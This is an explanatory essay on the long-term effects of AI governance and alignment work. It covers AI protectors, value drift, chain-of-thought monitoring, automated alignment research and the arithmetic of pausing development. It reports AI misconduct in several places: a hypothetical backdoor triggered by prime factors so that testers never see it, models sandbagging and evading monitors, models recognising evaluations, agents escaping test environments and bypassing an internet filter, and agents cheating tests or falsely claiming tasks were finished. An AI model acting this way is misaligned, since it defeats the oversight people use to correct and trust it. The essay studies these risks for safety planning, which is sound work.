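But this calculation again assumes that failures are independent. Many of the guards would be copies of the same system, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all, and an attacker who found it could complete all seven steps unnoticed. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about attacks on the institution. They worry that some hacks could cause worldwide problems if power were sufficiently centralised but not in a more divided world.

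Noticing every step might also require watching everybody. One thorough option, short of replacing the population, is to have an AI system watch each person all the time. By one estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At the faster rate, the cost would drop to about $2 trillion a year after ten years, but at the slower rate it would still be almost $20 trillion a year after twenty.

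They expect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution might only have to control extremely destructive weapons and stop unauthorised groups from leaving for other planets, where they could build up strength beyond its reach. How much surveillance this requires depends on how easy the weapons are to make.

### Would it keep its original goals?

An AI's goals can change even if its data is copied perfectly, because goals depend on ideas whose meaning can change. For example, an AI whose job is to preserve democracy has to know who counts as a voter. If people could one day make a million digital copies of themselves, the AI would need to know whether every copy had a vote. The founders might never have discussed this, and the AI would have to learn so much about the new world before it could answer that it would not be quite the same mind they had stored.

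Testing also has limits. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but no known method can recover the primes from a large enough product in a reasonable time. A disloyal AI could therefore plan to misbehave only when shown the prime factors of one such product. Testers could not produce those factors, so they would never see the bad behaviour. They might still discover the plan by examining the AI's internal workings, if they had learnt to interpret them. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AI could more likely than not build it.

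An institution afraid enough of drift could keep its systems away from troubling arguments, or end philosophical and technological progress altogether. This might keep it stable for millions of years, but it could then lack the technology to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

It would also preserve its founders' mistakes, since correcting an error can look just like drift to those who still believe it. A government that had perfectly preserved the values of a slave-owning society in 1700 would have treated the movement to abolish slavery as a fault to repair. Methods that guard against drift would block moral progress equally well, unless the founders had left room for it.

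### Dangers that nobody has thought of

Even a loyal and capable AI protector might face a danger that nobody had foreseen. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually give people abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they govern the world very differently. He asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make at home. Ordinary policing could not have stopped everyone who wanted to use one. Bostrom argues that humanity might need constant surveillance and effective global government to survive such a discovery.

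Aligned AI might provide both, and could greatly improve humanity's chance of survival. In Sittler's example, humanity has to develop 500 dangerous technologies, each with an independent 1% risk, and has less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. If aligned AI arrives after the first ten and lowers the risk from each of the others to 0.1%, the chance of surviving all 500 rises to 55%. If it lowers the risk from each to 0.001%, the chance is about 90%, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from the first ten.

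The protection depends on aligned AI handling technologies that don't yet exist well. It could test inventions in isolated places, or delay them until it had prepared a defence. But it would have no time to prepare if a dangerous discovery came as a surprise and took effect at once. Banning all new research would avoid that danger but cause the stagnation described above.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. If the draws are independent, no invention can make a later one less dangerous, which contradicts Bostrom's own view that better government could make the world safe. This criticism helps the case for aligned AI, because aligned AI could change how dangerous later inventions are.

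*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* opposes Bostrom's remedy, however. In the discussion under the essay, its author adds that watching everybody would probably do more harm than good even if we knew that a catastrophic invention was coming, and certainly would without new ways of restraining governments. Another participant thinks the essay is one-sided and contains errors. The author seems too confident about the harm, since extinction would be worse than most kinds of surveillance. But the worry about restraining governments is serious, especially if they have AI to enforce their decisions.

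### The danger of making a mistake permanent

A dictator with aligned AI could use it to replace the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse orders or join a coup. MacAskill adds that those who gain such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A regime able to design the next generation could also create people who sincerely approved of it, and so would not need to spy on them.

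Setting up a protector might end a recurring risk of extinction, but it would mean taking a one-off risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Less dramatic mistakes could also become permanent. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If so, immortal voters, or parents who designed their children to agree with them, could end that progress even in a democracy.

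People might try to avoid such mistakes by taking longer to decide, but the world could be dangerous while they waited. Suppose an AI-run world order founded today has a 10% chance of being a tyranny, and the tyranny would be as bad as the hoped-for order would be good. Founding it now is then worth 80% as much as a guaranteed good order. If another century of thought halved the chance of tyranny, the figure would rise to 90%, provided humanity survived the century. The table shows the result, leaving out the value of the century itself because it is comparatively small.

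| Existential risk during the century of waiting | Act now | Wait a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 89% |
| 11% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% |

On these invented numbers, waiting is better if the risk is below about 11%, so people who believe the present risk is very high have the most reason to accept a hasty and imperfect settlement. Anyone who hoped to rule the world would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

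The founders could reduce the problem by making fewer things permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes its founders approve of, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. It might forbid coups and weapons of mass destruction forever but leave taxes, borders and most other questions to later generations. The founders would still have to decide who could vote and what counted as reflection. Voters can also choose badly, but a later generation could correct most bad choices.

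### One world government or several strong powers

A world protected by AI could still be divided among several powers. MacAskill also describes a permanent balance between such powers, which would be possible if defending territory were much easier than conquering it, a condition that international relations scholars call "defence dominance". In the past it was always temporary, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. It might become permanent if defenders still had the advantage once there were no new technologies left to discover. It might also arise between star systems, in which case whoever settled each system first could keep it indefinitely.

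How fast AI improves partly determines which arrangement is more likely. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, even if its lead is small at first. If Thorstad is right that growth will be slower, the others have more time to catch up, and a balance of power becomes more plausible.

Several independent powers would protect better than one world government against a tyranny that ruled everybody. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Under one world government, all of humanity then has a 10% chance of ending up under tyranny. With five independent powers, the chance that all five become tyrannies is 1 in 100,000. On average, 10% of people live under tyranny in either case. But with five powers, at least one would almost certainly stay free, and a free society can influence its neighbours.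 The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

A single world government might be better at preventing extinction. Strong defences protect a country from invasion, but not from a disease that spreads everywhere before anyone detects it. If each of five powers has an independent 0.1% chance per century of letting somebody release such a disease, the risk to humanity is about 0.5% per century. With a world government as careful as each of them, the risk would be 0.1%. If this were the only risk, humanity could expect to last about 20,000 years with five powers and 100,000 with one government.

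AI-enforced treaties might combine some advantages of both. Countries would govern themselves, while AI systems they had built and inspected together would police only a short list of dangers, such as engineered diseases and hostile AI. These systems would have to be strong enough to act against any one country, so the countries would need to be very sure that nobody could take control of the systems or give them new tasks. Countries would probably have to agree to this before any of them had a decisive lead, since a country that expected to dominate the others would have little reason to sign.

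## Which technical safety work has lasting effects?

People have to learn how to align AI before aligned AI can protect anyone. Most alignment research uses current models, which developers tend to replace within a year or two, so its results could go out of date quickly.

There are three ways the effects of safety research can outlast the models it was first done on. It may produce knowledge, such as a proof, that also holds for later systems. It may change how one decisive generation of AI turns out, after which nobody needs the method. Or it may help build a field, with trained people and good tools, that keeps producing results.

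### What a head start is worth

A discovery can stay true forever, but if another team would have made it two years later, the first team has only brought it forward by two years. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that a lasting effect must pass three tests: history could easily have gone without it, it persists for a good part of civilisation's future, and we can predict whether it makes that future better or worse. A discovery that others would soon have made fails the first test, unless something irreversible happens before they would have made it.

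Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published a forecast of when AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work. Ord calculates in *Broad Timelines* that this forecast implies a 35% chance of such AI arriving during the next American presidential term, from 2029 to 2033, and a 13% chance in the term after that. If we spread each figure evenly over four years, a two-year head start in the next term has a 17.5% chance of covering the arrival of such AI, and one in the following term has a 6.5% chance.

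Suppose a result would cut the risk from that AI from 10% to 8%. A two-year head start in the next term would then lower the expected risk by 0.35 percentage points rather than the full two. If AI is a one-off danger and all other risks stay at 0.01% a century, that reduction is worth 35 present-day centuries. If the other risks stay at 7% a century, it is worth about a twentieth of a present-day century.

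The head start is worth less if AI instead poses a steady risk of 0.1% a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth for two years removes only 0.04 percentage points, and the risk continues afterwards.

The same discount applies to building a field. A training programme adds a researcher only if that person would not have joined the field otherwise. If she would have joined three years later anyway, the programme adds three years of work, plus whatever other people learn from her during those years.

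### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many AI models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read these steps and flag signs that the model intends harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

The opportunity comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Information moves upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and the model can send a result back to the bottom only by writing it down. On hard enough problems, it therefore has to use its notes as working memory, and people can usually understand them because the model learnt language from human text. On easier problems, models often write down their reasoning anyway, but they don't have to.

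Korbak and colleagues described several ways the notes could become less useful. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers might make a model's notes drift away from readable English. If developers train the notes to look acceptable, even indirectly, the notes may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. New kinds of network might also let models reason at length internally.

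Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. In September 2026, 14 months after it appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, part of which uses a design of the last kind. A block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). Studies have found that such designs use 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied to critics that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected that monitoring might get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design.

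According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its notes and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

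OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. Astra may misbehave less, but some of the drop could come from its notes revealing less.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes of the trend. It reports that models that predict text better can solve more problems without notes, and that some design changes have the same effect. A model can also gain more control over its notes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text from other models. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

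Part of the decline comes from a choice about costs. Inc. Russia mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that a small model with long notes can sometimes match a larger one with short notes. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

Tests outside OpenAI support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the features that let monitors catch misbehaviour have weakened.

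A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which the institute had one OpenAI model check records of another's violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped.

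The method has already been useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. Even if the method works for only a few years, its effect could be permanent if it exposes a serious fault in the decisive generation of AI. If that generation arrives after the notes stop being informative, most of the direct benefit will be gone.

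Developers could make the method last longer by giving up some efficiency. Kokotajlo fears that even if OpenAI goes no further, other companies will, and he has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### Theory and interpretability

Some researchers study theoretical questions about alignment, such as how a person could check the work of a system that knows far more than they do. A proof stays valid, but its assumptions may stop describing the systems people build. For example, an ordinary transformer still has to write down long chains of reasoning, but this applies less to a transformer that can repeat some of its layers. A theory that assumes little about how an AI works is less vulnerable to such changes, though it may also be less useful to engineers.

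Theory can also be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs from conceptual research, which they can check mainly by thinking about it. He adds that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good. A mistaken theory could therefore last as long as a correct one and mislead many people.

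Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly, so their methods might still work when monitoring its written reasoning does not. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought the field needed further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable, practical tools for supervising AI agents.

Developers already use activation probes, simple tools that check a model's internal activity for particular patterns. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system. Other AI systems then review the model's reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary.

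When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into the company's systems. When an agent got past OpenAI's internet filter in September, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the attack when it ran the replay. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed.

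Engineers build a probe for a particular model and usually have to build another for the next one. The procedure for building probes may last longer, along with general knowledge about how networks represent information, but a very different kind of network could make both much less useful. If researchers learnt to recognise deception in any network, that knowledge would outlast any single probe and remain useful when models no longer needed to write out their reasoning.

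### Evaluations

An evaluation is useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour elsewhere. In a September 2026 assessment of its own security incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as serious as that seen in the incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a hacking exercise that a model can complete only by going beyond its permitted targets.

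Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it. In a November study that Exame describes, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions sampled from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. If models can easily recognise an evaluation, passing it gives developers less reason for confidence.

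Individual tests become too easy as models improve, and developers learn less from a test once they have trained a model to pass it. The discovery behind a test can stay useful for longer, because once somebody has identified a new kind of failure and found a way to recognise it, others can write harder tests for later models. The discovery may still make little difference if the failure is common, since people would probably have noticed it in ordinary use anyway. Finding a rare failure is more likely to make a lasting difference, especially if it would otherwise first appear in a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

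### Training methods and automated researchers

Developers use training methods to correct the failures that evaluations reveal. These methods depend on a person or some measure being able to tell good behaviour from bad. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post, gives the usual reason to expect these methods to become obsolete: people will not be able to supervise AI reliably once it is much more capable than they are.

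A training method can also lose its value when AI finds a better one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this possibility during Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and for each one picked a small open-weight model with plenty of room for improvement.

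Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score on several benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's results.

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also used other AI systems to check the agents' code and banned the agents from copying answers from stronger models.

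The agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150.

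This comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

In a further experiment that was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

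Chen and colleagues studied only failures they could measure, and did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their check on general abilities could miss a drop of about ten percentage points. The small models also got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

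### Will AI redo today's research?

AI is already starting to do research on training methods that a benchmark can score. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that corrected several safety failures with little human help. A month later, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Someone who spends this year refining such methods by hand may get results only a few months before AI would have.

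Earlier human work still helped the agents. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although this was a single comparison. People had also decided which failures to study and how to measure them, and the agents would have had no score to improve for a failure that nobody had noticed.

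Other research may be much harder to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next and to judge whether it is safe. Some of this work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear right answers. But somebody also has to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had the power to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can safely find out by giving it that power.

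Even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could answer such questions wrongly. Training rewards it for research that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones the judges don't notice. Copies of the same model may also share a false assumption, and a thousand experiments that all depend on it could look like overwhelming evidence.

Scientists have made long-lasting mistakes without using AI. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Physicists had time to correct their error, but in alignment a company might act on a mistaken safety assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the mistake.

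Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when people give AI work that they cannot easily check. Current errors are often easier to spot. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

Small error rates would add up over many generations of AI systems. If each handover to a new generation carried an independent 5% chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of ten successful handovers in a row would be about 60%. Research that halved the error rate would raise that chance to about 78%. The benefit could last long after the techniques were out of date, because each generation's alignment would depend on the alignment of the one before.

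Carlsmith takes the same problem seriously but is more hopeful about automation. He thinks developers should first aim for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he expects to be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Such systems could begin with research that experiments can check, including research on better ways to evaluate conceptual work, and people could supervise them throughout. He adds that companies have a commercial reason to help, because they need to solve similar problems to automate other kinds of work.

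AI may therefore take over most work on today's training methods, while human research on how to supervise and evaluate AI determines whether people can trust the results. That makes supervision research more likely to have lasting importance, provided it is ready before developers hand over the work. Developers might not wait, and Carlsmith considers a lack of time one of the most serious ways the plan could fail.

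### When to do which work

Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that it may be wise to leave some problems to later researchers if they will have better tools. He reasoned that people see distant dangers poorly, so they may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or do something others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

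Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, less effort is wasted if it changes course sooner. Training makes people more productive for the rest of their careers, and new researchers can recruit and train others. Ord thought that work on growth or direction could plausibly be ten times as valuable when done early. He also noted that some research has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start sooner, but he was unsure how much this mattered.

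He was writing when surveys of experts suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI able to take over the world if misaligned, is now 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts is 2030.

The case for growing the movement is much weaker if less time remains. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, that would take about 25 years. An hour spent in 2026 would grow to only two hours by 2030 and nine by 2038. A student who starts a doctorate now might finish in 2031. That would probably be too late if Kokotajlo is right, but it would be seven years before Ord's median date of 2038.

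The case against specific research is also weaker than it was in 2014, when researchers had to guess what advanced AI would look like. Today they can study agents that have broken into real companies. They can still choose the wrong problem, as the rapid changes in AI models' written reasoning show, but they will find out sooner. A commenter on Ord's essay had already argued in 2014 that concrete research teaches people things they would never learn by planning, and gives a movement something to form around.

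Automated researchers are the kind of later tool Ord had in mind. They give people a reason to postpone work that AI will soon do cheaply, but not work that must be finished before anyone can trust the AI. Adding more agents won't speed up some of that work much. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when models work for days at a time, so each experiment on those failures will take much longer than their half-hour training runs.

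Ord now recommends planning for the whole range of dates when advanced AI might arrive. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be planning too much around it. New fields can still be worth starting if there is time for them to grow. When the researcher Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

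## Do laws, institutions and delays reduce AI risk or postpone it?

Many proposals for governing AI aim to gain time by halting or slowing the most advanced work. If people don't use that time, the delay only postpones the danger.

### What a pause does to the total risk

Suppose the first superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that if it doesn't cause one, it will protect humanity from every other existential risk. Until it exists, those other risks total 0.07% a year, or about 7% a century, which matches Ord's estimates for risks other than AI.

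If developers build the system today, the total risk is 10%. If governments stop them for ten years and they then build the same system in the same way, humanity has to survive ten years of the other risks before taking the same 10% risk, so the total rises to 10.6%. People the AI would have killed get up to ten more years of life, which is worth a lot, but humanity's long-run prospects are slightly worse.

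The pause lowers the total risk only if people use it to make the system safer. The table shows the total risk with a ten-year pause. Without a pause, the total risk is 10%.

| Other risks per year | AI risk stays at 10% | AI risk falls by 1% of its level each year | Falls by 5% | Falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.07% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.2% | 11.8% | 10.8% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
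| 1% | 18.6% | 17.7% | 15.0% | 12.7% |

We can also ask whether to extend a pause by one more year. Let b be the chance of some other existential catastrophe during that year, p the AI risk at the start of it, and d the number of percentage points by which the year's work lowers the AI risk. Waiting is better if (1 − b)(1 − p + d) is greater than 1 − p. When b is small, this means roughly

d > b(1 − p).

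The factor 1 − p appears because another catastrophe changes the outcome only if humanity would have survived the AI. If other risks are 0.07% a year and AI risk is 10%, then to offset those other risks, a year's work has to remove 0.063 percentage points of AI risk, less than a hundredth of the total. If other risks are 1% a year, it has to remove 0.9 points.

As AI risk falls, each further year of delay removes less of it. If research eliminates 5% of the remaining AI risk each year and other risks are 0.07% a year, the best time to end the delay is after about 39 years. AI risk is then about 1.4%, and total risk, including the risk during the delay, is about 4%. Nobody knows the real rate of progress, and it could be close to zero if researchers spent the delay on a mistaken theory.

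The objection that a pause prolongs exposure to other risks also depends on superintelligence ending those risks. If they would continue at the same level afterwards, a pause adds no exposure. The objection should therefore worry mainly people who expect aligned AI to make the world safe. They also have to consider that existing AI systems could make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping someone design a biological weapon.

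### Why Bostrom prefers a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) recommends a much shorter wait than 39 years because he counts only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

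Let x be the risk that the system kills everybody at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If the system would add only 20 years to people's lives, x must be below 33%.

On this view, delay has a serious downside because people keep dying of ordinary causes. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay, about 36 times the 0.07% risk to humanity in the example above. If the AI risk is 10%, research would have to lower it by about 2.2 percentage points, rather than 0.063, to justify waiting another year. Two people could therefore agree about how fast AI is getting safer and still disagree about a pause, because one is concerned with people now alive and the other with every later generation.

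Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they release it widely, because they can then examine the real system and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

Suppose a year's research now would lower the AI risk from 10% to 9.5%, but a year's research with the finished system would lower it from 10% to 5%. Only the later pause would pass the 2.2-point test. Under many of Bostrom's settings, the best policy is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

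He also finds that basing the length of the pause on test results is better than fixing it beforehand. Developers could launch soon if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests in his model can detect a terrible system, but they are usually too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Both pauses in the illustration would pass the test for humanity's long-run survival, which requires only 0.063 points. Bostrom meant to analyse timing from that perspective as well, but he writes in his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set the subject aside and may never return to it. His results are therefore a good reason for people who care mostly about present lives to oppose a long delay, but they are little help in judging its effect on the distant future.

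### How long a pause could last, and how it could go wrong

A pause also has to last long enough to be useful. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a worldwide halt, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

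Judging by these rough figures, one country could probably manage the pause of a few months that Bostrom sometimes recommends, but not a pause of decades. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt that could last decades, so they need almost every country to join.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill explains why the two leading countries might cheat. If AI began to improve very quickly, a government that briefly broke its promise might overtake its rival before the rival noticed. He is still somewhat hopeful, because political leaders have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, and spies would probably discover a large secret programme. Each government would then know that cheating would bring retaliation, which makes cooperation easier.

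Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make matters worse. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and then keep it.

Developers could also make up for lost time quickly. Suppose a pause limits the size of training runs, but the combined efficiency of hardware and software triples each year. After five years, the same money buys 243 times as much effective training. If the limit then ends suddenly, developers can build systems far beyond any that safety researchers have studied. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in small steps.

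### Limits on computing power

Governments can enforce a limit on training because the most advanced systems need thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies make. Scher and colleagues propose to ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and to supervise any run above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train its R1 model. Under the proposal, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a supervised building.

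Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

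The next table shows how soon the proposed limits would stop working against a particular system if nobody tightened them. The middle column gives the time until an unsupervised run of 10<sup>22</sup> calculations could produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. The last column gives the time until a system that now needs 10,000 chips needs only 16.

| Yearly improvement in training methods | From 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> calculations | From 10,000 chips to 16 |
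|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 16 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

The agreement would allow the authorities to keep lowering the limits, but lower limits affect more people and more harmless uses. *The Closing Window* concludes that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

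Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. Limits on computing power would not slow the research enough by themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines a collection of past improvements to estimate how many of them researchers could have developed under a cap. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, although strict ones might slow it somewhat.

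Restricting research is harder to enforce than restricting chips, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell what a mathematician is working on. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress may also become faster than any ever recorded. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that later advances could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

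A limit that lasts six years could still do permanent good. Suppose a few closely supervised laboratories develop an AI that could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and the limits stop anyone else from training one for six years. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve ventilation in public buildings and set up systems to detect new diseases early. When the limits failed, an AI with the same ability would do much less harm.

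Limits on training don't stop thieves from running a model they have already copied, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

Companies can both adopt and drop safety rules faster than governments can. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out several levels of capability and the protections required at each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

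The company gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to do the latter alone.

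Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has, or is about to have, an AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is under control. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system has good protections and Anthropic's own are worse.

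Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause even if no other developer did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

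Karnofsky's main practical argument is that Anthropic had no plausible way to meet the old policy's security requirement in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The policy seemed to require protection against government-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought this could happen within two years. He also doubts that one company's pause would persuade anyone else to act, because a company may be unable for a long time to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. For example, Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

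Karnofsky may be right that a pause by one company would have achieved little, but his argument also shows why such a pledge is a weak long-term safeguard. Competition creates much of the pressure to cut corners, and the company withdrew the pledge because it was concerned about competitors. Karnofsky doubts that either version could keep the risk low as long as it was voluntary.

Even so, the old policy had effects that outlasted it. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters that block such requests largely because the policy required them, and the company kept the filters when it dropped the pledge. According to GovAI, such policies also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

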